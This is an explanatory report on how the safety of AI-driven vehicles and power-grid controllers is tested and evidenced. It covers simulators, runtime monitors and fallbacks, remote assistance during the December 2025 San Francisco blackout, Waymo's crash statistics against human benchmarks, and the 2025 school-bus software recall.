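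The model that came first was built from OmniDreams, but it also came first in NuRec, so being built from one of the simulators cannot fully explain its result. The *NVIDIA OmniDreams* experiment treats NuRec as a strong stand-in for reality because the experiment counts incidents only within 4 metres of the recorded path. Further away, where the car is doing something the human driver did not, NuRec's images quickly become less realistic.

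Even if a simulator ranks versions of a driving model correctly, the failure rates it gives may still be wrong. If three versions fail 1, 2 and 3 times per 1,000 simulated trips but 10, 20 and 30 times per 1,000 real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly but understates their failure rates tenfold. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) shows a smaller gap for robots that handle objects. Simulated and real results were strongly correlated, but the simulated scores were slightly higher.

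### The dispute over end-to-end driving

A pure end-to-end system uses a neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that such systems fall short of the company's safety standard at the scale of its service. Waymo did not publish test results to support his claim. It also argues that people cannot easily understand how these systems reach decisions. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants would favour a company with its long head start.

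The designs have more in common than the dispute suggests. Waymo's foundation model allows end-to-end training, which uses errors in the final path to correct earlier parts of the model. Tesla's network can also produce a readable description of objects, road boundaries and traffic lights. According to EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools*, engineers use these descriptions to find faults, but the car does not use them to drive. A correct description is therefore weak evidence of safe driving, since the network could identify a pedestrian and still choose a path that hits them.

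Tesla expects its approach to generalise because the network learns from so much driving. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argues that the network can learn subtle value judgments. How much room to give a wobbling cyclist, for instance, is hard to write as a rule. KOCPC's *How does Tesla achieve full self-driving?* (2025) describes an October 2025 talk in which Elluswamy emphasised the scale of Tesla's data and its simulator.

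According to notes that Merritt posted on Elluswamy's talk, evaluation is the hardest challenge, because models that do well offline may fail on the road. Tesla replays past failures in its simulator to check that a new version handles them. Passing this test is good evidence that Tesla has fixed a known fault, but it does not establish an upper limit on the rate of new ones. The talk explains how Tesla develops its system, but a safety case would also have to state an operating domain and a tolerable level of risk.

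Wayve, a British company, builds an end-to-end driving system that does not need detailed maps. Its main evidence that the system generalises is the range of places where it has driven. In slides hosted by the International Telecommunication Union, Wayve reports hands-off driving in 90 major cities in three months. This supports the claim that the system can drive in many places, but to work out how often a person has to take over, readers would also need the distance driven and the number of takeovers.

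Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, does not expect more data alone to remove the model's errors. In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says Wayve needs a design that is functionally safe and supports a "robust behavioral safety case". Wayve has also said that results from early studies with its GAIA-3 world model closely match those from real driving, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Readers would need a measure of agreement and the number of drives to compare this claim with Waabi's score.

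In September 2026, Wayve launched rides in London with Uber under human supervision (Wayve, 2026). *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) explains that the cars operate under private hire licences, which legally require a driver. The driver's presence is therefore not evidence that the system failed a safety test, but the service does not yet provide any rider-only miles, meaning miles driven with no human driver in the car.

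Nvidia argues that reasoning in words should help its Alpamayo models generalise to rare situations. Outsiders can test Alpamayo 1, which is openly released. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not released the 80,000 hours of training data or the training recipe, so outsiders cannot check how well the data covered a particular hazard.

KE:SAI also trained a much simpler, camera-only model in less than a day on one machine with eight graphics processors. This model scored higher in AlpaSim than Alpamayo 1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5. Short scenes close to a recorded path may give a model little chance to benefit from broader knowledge, so the result does not show which model would drive more safely in an unfamiliar city.

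## Independent checks, fallbacks and human operators

Tests before release cannot find every fault in a model, so engineers also limit what it can do in service. The model proposes actions, and other components or people decide whether they take effect. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "bounded deployment" for restricting an AI system's authority, its connections to other systems and how far the damage from an error can spread. Typical restrictions are narrow permissions, human approval and a way to undo actions. The safety case must then include good evidence that the restrictions work.

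### One cycle of a runtime monitor

Suppose a model controls a driverless shuttle by proposing a path ten times a second. A separate runtime monitor checks each path against fixed limits, such as a minimum distance to any obstacle. If the path passes, the shuttle follows it for the next tenth of a second. If it fails, a simple fallback controller brakes the shuttle to a stop. This design, called a Simplex architecture, combines a capable but unproven controller with a monitor and a simple controller that has been verified.

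The monitor has to check more than the next tenth of a second, because a path can avoid a collision for that long and still bring the shuttle too close to an obstacle to stop. It should approve a path only if the fallback could still stop the shuttle afterwards. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to engage and then reduce the speed by 5 metres per second every second, the shuttle travels 0.8 metres during the cycle, 1.7 metres before the brakes engage and 6.9 metres while braking. The monitor should let the shuttle continue at this speed only if at least 9.4 metres of road ahead are clear.

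If a safe stop is possible at the start, and every approval keeps one possible, the shuttle never reaches a position from which it cannot stop. This holds however bad the model's proposals are, but only under four conditions:

- The limits capture the hazard. A minimum distance to obstacles does not keep the shuttle out of deep water.
- The monitor has the true state. On a wet road where the shuttle slows by only 3 metres per second every second, it needs 14.1 metres, so a monitor that assumes a dry road will approve dangerous paths.
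- The monitor acts in time. Every extra half second of checking adds 4.2 metres to the distance the shuttle needs.
- The fallback is safe from that state. Braking to a stop is usually safe on a quiet street, but not on a railway crossing.

A monitor can also be too strict. If it rejects many safe paths, the shuttle will often brake unnecessarily, and the vehicles behind may hit it. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the monitor rejects safe paths as well as how often it approves dangerous ones.

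### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo describes its onboard validation layer as a separate, "AI-based" system that checks every path the Driver proposes against traffic laws and physical limits. The layer blocks any path that breaks a limit or risks a collision. It also uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

The risk from using learned components depends on the layer's design. If conventional code enforces the physical limits and the learned part can only reject additional paths, mistakes by the learned part may cause needless stops but cannot weaken those limits. If the learned part can overrule the code, or estimates the distances that the code checks, the layer is only as dependable as the learned part. Waymo has not said which design it uses.

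It is also unclear how independent the layer's information is. Waymo says the decoder that generates paths in its foundation model also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on these signals, it may share the decoder's errors. A check based on raw lidar measurements would be more independent, because it could detect a solid object that the foundation model had missed.

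But the layer could not detect a lane closure from lidar alone. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101, without a collision or injury. A car can pass between traffic cones without coming close to hitting anything, so a collision check could approve that path. A check against traffic law would reject it only if the system recognised the closure.

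These incidents show that the complete system, including its validation layer, can let a car enter a closed road, but not which condition failed. Waymo has not disclosed what the layer did in these incidents, how long its check takes, or what the car does after a rejection.

### A power-flow check on a switching action

Conventional software can check a proposed power grid action using known equations. *Fine-Tuning LLMs to Generate Economical and Reliable Actions for the Power Grid* (2026) applies this approach to the shutoffs that utilities use to reduce wildfire risk. A language model produces a machine-readable list of additional lines to disconnect, so existing grid-analysis tools can test the plan before anyone carries it out.

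*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (2026) examines a similar check for a local network where the operator limits how much power solar panels and other small generators may export. Before relaxing the limits, the operator predicts the resulting voltages using a digital copy of the network. The basic check approves the change if the measurements pass a test for bad data and the highest predicted voltage satisfies:

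predicted voltage ≤ maximum voltage − safety margin

The prediction depends on an estimate of the network's current state and on records of its equipment, and both can be wrong. Voltages here are fractions of their nominal value, with an allowed range of 0.95 to 1.05. Suppose the margin is 0.01, so a change passes if the highest predicted voltage is no more than 1.04. A change with a predicted high of 1.035 passes. But if the records contain the wrong setting for a voltage regulator, and the real voltage is 0.02 higher than predicted, it will reach 1.055, which is above the limit. A second power-flow program using the same records would make the same mistake. To find the error, the operator needs separate evidence, such as readings from a meter that the first calculation did not use.

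The time available also limits what a check can cover. The N-1 criterion requires a grid to keep running within its limits after losing any single line, transformer or generator, so a full check has to simulate each loss. In *Scalable Iterative Algorithm for Solving Optimal Transmission Switching with De-energization* (2025), this took 12 seconds for a test grid with 118 buses, while a simplified linear method took less than 10 milliseconds. Either is fast enough if a person has several minutes to consider a switching plan.

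Automatic control of a grid's frequency leaves much less time to check each action. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026) found full simulation of a 48-generator system too slow and used a simplified model that takes less than a millisecond. The check predicts the frequency over the next second and rejects an action if the frequency would fall to 59.4 Hz, at which point the grid automatically disconnects customers, or change by more than 0.5 Hz per second.

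A dangerous action could still pass the check. If the frequency fell steadily from 60 Hz at 0.4 Hz per second, it would be 59.6 Hz at the end of the one second the check covers, which is within both limits. Half a second later it would reach 59.4 Hz unless other controls had slowed the fall. A later check might catch the problem but would leave less time to respond.

The fallback needs its own evidence. Rejecting a switching action leaves the grid as it was, which is safe only if the grid was already secure. If the operator needed the action because a line was overloaded, doing nothing could let the line overheat. The safety case would have to include another response, such as reducing demand.

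### Verifying the boundary instead of the model

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes verifying the boundary around a foundation model rather than the model itself. In its Foundation Model Assurance Stack, the model assists other components and does not control the vehicle or machine directly. For example, it might turn camera images into a symbolic world model, an explicit description of the objects in a scene and their relationships. Other software can reason about this description and check it against rules. During operation, a monitor can transfer control to a verified safe controller.

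Written contracts specify what each component can assume about its inputs and what its outputs must satisfy. Under such a contract, a perception model that reports a pedestrian would also have to supply its evidence, its uncertainty, how long the report remains valid and the conditions in which it is reliable. When those conditions did not hold, it would have to report "unknown", so that the car could slow down instead of acting on a guess.

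Zheng and colleagues consider foundation models too large and open-ended to verify as a whole, but engineers can state and prove properties of contracts and conventional software. They cite a smaller precedent, in which researchers verified safety properties of an emergency-braking controller trained by reinforcement learning. The proof covered the controller together with a model of the vehicle's motion. The full stack is a research agenda, so it has no operating record yet to show how well it works.

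### The argument for mathematical guarantees

In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) argues that "probably safe" is not good enough for power grids. Dalrymple wrote as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. He argues that tests cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid can face, and that fixing one failure can create another. For instance, a rule that stops an AI system from shutting down power stations when demand is high could also block a necessary emergency shutdown.

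In his alternative, experts first express the safety requirements and the grid's behaviour as equations. An AI system must then prove mathematically that a proposed application will stay within the required limits. A separate program checks the proof before anyone deploys the application. The operators do not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because a sound checker will reject an invalid one. After deployment, they monitor whether the real grid still matches the equations.

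The argument is strongest for rare combinations of events. A network with 40 switches has 2^40 possible combinations of settings, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at one per millisecond would take 35 years, and each would need further tests for different levels of demand. A proof can cover every combination, including ones no tester would think to try.

A proof covers only the requirements someone has written down. One of Dalrymple's examples is a rule that voltage must never fall below a certain level. A system could satisfy that rule while the voltage rose high enough to damage equipment. Zheng and colleagues suggest using foundation models to search regulations and accident reports for missing requirements, and other tools to check the results. They describe a system called SAFE that turns crash reports into simulated scenarios. These scenarios can uncover hazards that have already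 caused a crash, but they are less likely to reveal new ones.

Both proposals also depend on an accurate model of the world. In the example of the incorrectly recorded voltage regulator, an action could be proved safe on the recorded network and still be unsafe on the real one. Dalrymple says his guarantee applies only when conditions match the mathematical model. Monitoring can reveal a mismatch only where suitable measurements exist, and someone has to decide how large a mismatch should trigger the fallback. Zheng and colleagues suggest setting such thresholds through testing, but acknowledge that this provides no formal guarantee.

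Mathematical guarantees are more promising for power grids than for city streets, because grid operators can measure many of the quantities involved, while no equation determines whether a row of traffic cones closes a lane.

### The San Francisco blackout

When software cannot resolve a situation, it often falls back on a person. A Waymo car can send a question to a remote assistant, who gives advice without taking over the steering or brakes. On 20 December 2025, this arrangement failed across much of San Francisco.

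A fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the local utility's customers in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

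Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. They had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began returning some cars to their depots because its own facilities had also lost power. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Responses slowed, and some cars stood at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

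During those 11 hours, the company logged 1,593 stops in the area that lasted at least two minutes. This figure includes stops caused by heavy traffic and other problems, so it overstates how many cars were waiting at dark signals. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. The 829 cars averaged almost two stops each, so the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) confuses stops with cars when it reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled.

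The effects were still serious. SFCTA counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve manually. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing.

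Koopman told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have problems. Under the usual classification of driving automation, a level 4 system must be able to fall back to a safe stopped state without human help. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a system that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong at level 3. A short wait at a junction may be safe for one car, but dozens of waiting cars can block an ambulance.

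### Why the remote assistants could not keep up

A simple queueing model can show how remote assistance that is sufficient on ordinary days can fail in a blackout. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that Waymo and six other companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help, so the request rates here are assumptions.

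Suppose a car normally makes one request an hour, and each request takes an assistant one minute. In a blackout, a car makes one request every ten minutes. If n cars are in the blackout area, the number of requests per minute is:

(3,000 − n)/60 + n/10 = 50 + n/12

The 70 assistants can answer 70 requests per minute.

| Cars in the blackout area | Requests per minute | Effect on waiting times |
|---|---|---|
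| 0 | 50 | About 1 request in 200 has to wait, for 3 seconds on average |
| 80 | 57 | About 1 request in 17 has to wait, for 4.5 seconds on average |
| 240 | 70 | There is no spare capacity, so delays build up |
| 800 | 117 at first | The average wait rises to more than 10 minutes |

The first two rows use a standard formula for queues with random arrivals. In the last row, the queue eventually levels off at about 740 cars, including roughly half of the cars in the blackout area, because a waiting car cannot make another request. If the assistants answered requests in the order they arrived, cars in other cities would wait just as long.

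An outage that affects 80 cars would reveal almost nothing about one that affects 800, so Waymo's success in smaller outages was weak evidence that it could handle larger ones. Its record on normal days is also misleading, because requests for help on those days are largely independent, whereas a blackout makes hundreds of cars need help at once. A blackout is a common-cause failure that can also affect the depots, the roads that recovery crews use and the telephone hotline.

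Smith speculates that poor systems for deciding which requests assistants answer first may cause delays to spiral, and points out that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a request from a car stuck behind another robotaxi does not help until the one in front moves.

In this example, keeping up with 800 affected cars would take at least 117 assistants, two-thirds more than on an ordinary day. Reducing the number of requests may be cheaper than adding assistants. Waymo now has alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out. A company official said that cars in such an area "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

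This solution shortens the queue by removing a human check that Waymo had added as a precaution. The safety case now needs evidence that the cars can cross dark junctions safely without a remote assistant's confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide only part of that evidence, because assistants had confirmed some of them.

It also addresses only one common cause. Knowing where traffic lights had lost power would not have prevented two other failures in 2026. On 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan after what police called a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Over the Fourth of July holiday, Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic, according to *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026).

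### How well people catch errors

An operator who responds in time may still make the wrong decision. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it properly. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator who is tired of alarms and short of time. When an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action, the operator accepts it because it appears to follow the usual procedure. The scenario is plausible, but it isn't evidence of how often operators would make this mistake.

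*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a school bus. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. This error differed from automation bias because the person overrode the car's cautious action. Waymo says its cars can reject bad advice, but this one followed it. The case shows that the human check and the car's own safeguards can fail together, but not how often they do.

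A grid operator could estimate how often its staff miss an AI adviser's errors by including wrong recommendations in simulator training. If the staff caught all 30 errors in a test, they might still miss almost one in ten, by the zero-failure rule. The test would also have to resemble normal work. If the adviser makes one error in 1,000 recommendations and a staff member reviews 20 per shift, that person would see an error only once every 50 shifts on average and might gradually stop checking carefully. A drill in which half the recommendations were wrong would make staff more alert, so it would underestimate how often they miss errors in normal work.

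Bounded deployment can limit the damage when a human check fails. A grid operator could let an AI system propose switching actions only one at a time, and only if staff can quickly reverse them. A robotaxi company could limit how many cars it runs in an area that depends on one substation, and automatically stop accepting new trips when requests for help reach a threshold. In the queue example, a threshold of 60 requests per minute would be reached with 120 cars in the blackout area, half the number that would use up the assistants' capacity.

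## The road record of driverless fleets

A fleet's record on public roads is evidence about the combined performance of the driving model, the safeguards around it and the remote staff who assist it. Waymo has the largest such record. Its Safety Impact Data Hub lists 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, and 82% fewer causing any injury. During the last year of that record, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes.

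### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo counts its crashes using the reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires from every operator of automated vehicles. Operators must report any contact that allegedly causes damage or injury, however slight. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph in 41% of Waymo's reported crashes. Police records omit most of these minor crashes, so Waymo's main comparisons cover only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag.

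The human figures come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. Waymo aligns them with its own data in four ways:

- It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, and leaves out freeways.
- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes.
- It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. Waymo counts each of its own cars that crashes, so it has to count human-driven cars the same way.
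- It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.

The last adjustment favours Waymo, but not by enough to change the conclusion. Without it, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or deploy airbags, because nobody has estimated how many of those go unreported. If some do, the true reduction is larger than the published one.

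Location has a bigger effect. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in the San Francisco benchmark but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate varies much less, from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. Its reduction relative to the human benchmark is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix, even though its cars have fewer injury crashes per mile in Phoenix. The headline reduction of 82% therefore depends partly on where Waymo drives, and it could be smaller in a city where people already crash less.

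### About 3 serious crashes against 58

The 95% figure is based on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, a reduction of 94.82%. Dividing 55 by 0.9482 gives 58 expected crashes, so Waymo had three. The city figures also add up to three, with one in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere.

A fleet that has 3 crashes could have a true average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, the exact 95% limits under a Poisson distribution, which is the usual model for counts of rare events. Compared with the 58 crashes expected from the human benchmark, that is a reduction of between 85% and 99%. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

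| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Three crashes are too few to measure Waymo's crash rate precisely, but enough to distinguish it from the human rate. Chance could explain the difference only if the benchmark overstated the human rate by a factor of more than six.

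Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence of safety. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have a 15% chance of having none.

The count of three could also rise. Waymo classifies a crash as serious only after it obtains the police report, and marks the crash "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication. If five unknown cases turned out to be serious, the total would be eight and the reduction would be 86%.

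### Peer review, insurance claims and objections

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles through January 2025 in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The study divides crashes into 11 types, and Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of them. The largest improvement was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96% lower (95% interval 87% to 99%).

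That last result is weak for the rarer crash types. In the newer data, Waymo had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with 13 expected from human drivers. By the same method as above, the true difference could be anything from a 68% reduction to a 31% increase. This uncertainty matters because head-on crashes are often severe.

Front-to-rear collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes (88 of about 183), but about a sixth of those in the human benchmark. Waymo includes crashes regardless of fault and does not say how often its car was the one hit from behind. Because the mix of crashes differs, a given fall in injury crashes does not necessarily mean an equal fall in deaths.

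Outsiders can repeat these calculations because Waymo publishes its miles by location and the official identifier of each crash. The mileage comes only from Waymo. Insurance claims provide a partly separate check because they do not depend on police reports. According to Waymo, a study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re found 76% fewer property damage claims over 3.8 million miles, and no bodily injury claims. But three of the study's six authors co-wrote one of Waymo's crash studies.

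A second insurance study, covering 25 million miles, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer bodily injury claims. This comparison addresses a common objection to the benchmark, that the average human drives an older car with fewer safety features.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover. Its record can therefore show that its cars crash less than the traffic around them, but not how they compare with careful drivers.

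Another objection is that robotaxis often travel empty, so fewer people are on board to be injured. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show how much the empty trips contributed to the fall in serious injuries. The higher crash rates late at night are harder to account for, because Waymo has no data on human mileage by hour.

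### Deaths and freeways

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers its mileage too small for a meaningful comparison. Its serious-injury category includes deaths, so any of the three crashes may have been fatal. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would be only borderline evidence that Waymo matches that rate. The national rate also includes driving on freeways and country roads.

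Waymo has also tested its software on simulated versions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it took the place of the driver who started it, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. These results suggest that the cars can avoid many of the mistakes that kill people. But the test contains only crashes that humans had, so it cannot reveal a fatal mistake that only a robotaxi would make.

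The comparison does not include freeways. Waymo began offering freeway rides only in November 2025, according to EVwire, and says it has too few freeway miles for a separate analysis. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had opened freeways in five of its 13 operating areas by November 2026. Applying the 95% figure to freeways would be a transfer claim, from streets with crossings and pedestrians to roads with higher speeds and different hazards.

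### How little other fleets' records allow

Every operator has to report its crashes to NHTSA, but calculating a crash rate also requires the number of rider-only miles driven. Waymo publishes this number voluntarily. David Zuby, chief research officer of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, has said he hopes other companies will do the same.

Some of the public evidence about Tesla's robotaxis is much more limited. In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition that alleges they speed in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied links to three videos. If the videos are genuine, they show that these cars can speed near a school. To estimate how often this happens, investigators would need to know how many school zones the cars drove through and at what speeds.

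A smaller fleet could still produce useful evidence fairly quickly. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the rule of 3/n, a company would need about 14 million rider-only miles without a serious crash to show that its cars are no worse. A thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would cover that distance in under five months. The company would have to publish its mileage, drive on comparable streets and exclude miles with a human supervisor on board, which rules out Wayve's rides in London. Nobody can calculate a crash rate from the stoppage of Baidu's cars in Wuhan, because it is a single incident.

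### A software release and the school buses

On 20 August 2025 Waymo issued a software release with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. It reached the fleet broadly in mid-September. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release, so the fault came from its interaction with the new prediction method.

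In the first known case, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. A news report described an incident in Atlanta on the same day, which may be the same one. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and along its other side.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October based on that single report. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it likely that similar incidents had already happened.

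Waymo's engineers had meanwhile noticed an increase in such events and found the cause. On 30 October the company decided to release a fix before the next regular release. It updated the cars between 5 and 17 November so that they prioritised staying still for a school bus over keeping out of its way.

The Austin school district recorded 19 violations. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* quotes the district's account of a car that passed a bus "while the student was still in the road". According to School Bus Fleet, the district also complained that five violations came after Waymo had offered reassurance in a letter of 5 November. Some of those violations may have involved cars still running the old software, since the update did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November.

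Waymo filed the recall, a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect, on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before 15 November, and reported no collisions. Waymo counted only citations it attributed to the software fault, while the school district counted every violation it had documented, whatever the cause.

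In the Austin incident of 12 January 2026, a remote assistant in Michigan gave a wrong answer that sent a car past a school bus. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, but its preliminary account suggests a different mechanism from the one in the recall. An update that makes the software wait for a school bus with active signals would do little to prevent errors in which a remote assistant wrongly tells the car that there is no such bus.

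The NTSB found that five human-driven passenger vehicles also passed the bus at that stop, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Waymo's safety board also considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall. The comparison with human drivers is relevant to the overall risk, but five drivers at one stop do not establish a rate. Unlike a driver's bad habit, a software fault is also present in every car with the same release.

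### Why the crash statistics missed the fault

None of the incidents linked to the recall involved a collision, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash count. Crash statistics are the same whether a car passes dozens of stopped buses without hitting a child or waits each time. Cameras on the buses, a news report and Waymo's own monitoring revealed the fault.

Even if the release had caused crashes, the serious-crash count would have been too small to show it. The faulty software was in wide use for about eight weeks, or 16 million miles at the fleet's pace that autumn. At Waymo's average rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance is 0.18. If the release had tripled that rate, there would still have been a 59% chance of no serious crashes. Injury crashes are more common, so a tripling from about 11 to 32 would have been noticeable, but a rise from 11 to 16 could easily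 have been mistaken for chance variation.

Waymo's published figures pool all its rider-only miles across software versions. Waymo defends this as normal practice in vehicle safety research and says that splitting the miles into smaller groups would weaken the statistics. Both points are fair for judging how the service has affected road safety so far. But a good average over many releases can hide a fault that one release introduced and every car repeated.

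Waymo uses its safety case and readiness process, rather than its average crash rate, to approve new software. It later checks them against the crash record. The school-bus fault is therefore more informative about the approval process than about the crash rate. It shows that a release can pass Waymo's checks with a fault that appears within weeks on the road.

A crash count also leaves out the circumstances of each crash. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) reports that this happened during the morning drop-off, with a crossing guard, other children and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and, according to Waymo, had minor injuries.

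Waymo argued that the car had greatly reduced the speed of the impact and called this a safety benefit (Education Week, 2026). NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been driving more cautiously before the child appeared. Quick braking is evidence of good reactions, but a slower approach might have avoided the collision. In the statistics, this crash is one of about 183 injury crashes, and its injury is recorded as minor.

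### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has solved the problem. According to NHTSA, most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles.

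This is strong evidence that the update did not end the problem, but it does not show that the update had no effect. Suppose there were 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 11 in the 50 weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by 80%. The total is concealed in NHTSA's public filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out, so readers cannot calculate the real change in rate. Some later incidents may also have had other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake in January.

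*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can break the law without being cited.

Waymo has not made public how many times its cars have met a stopped school bus. It has said only that they meet school buses thousands of times a week. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), investigators asked for the number of encounters with stopped buses for each car, the exact software version in each incident, and the rules under which a remote assistant may let a car proceed.

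If that means 2,000 encounters a week, the 12 citations came from roughly 14,000 encounters, or about one citation per 1,200. The real violation rate could be higher because some violations went uncited. It would be higher still if many of those buses had no signals on, because those encounters would not count as tests.

With so many encounters, Waymo could measure the effect of a fix within weeks. By the rule of 3/n, 3,000 encounters with signalling buses and no violation would show a rate below one in 1,000. Engineers could do much of this testing with recordings or simulation, without putting more children at risk. But a rate of one in 1,000 may not be good enough for a large fleet, because 2,000 encounters a week would still lead to about two violations.

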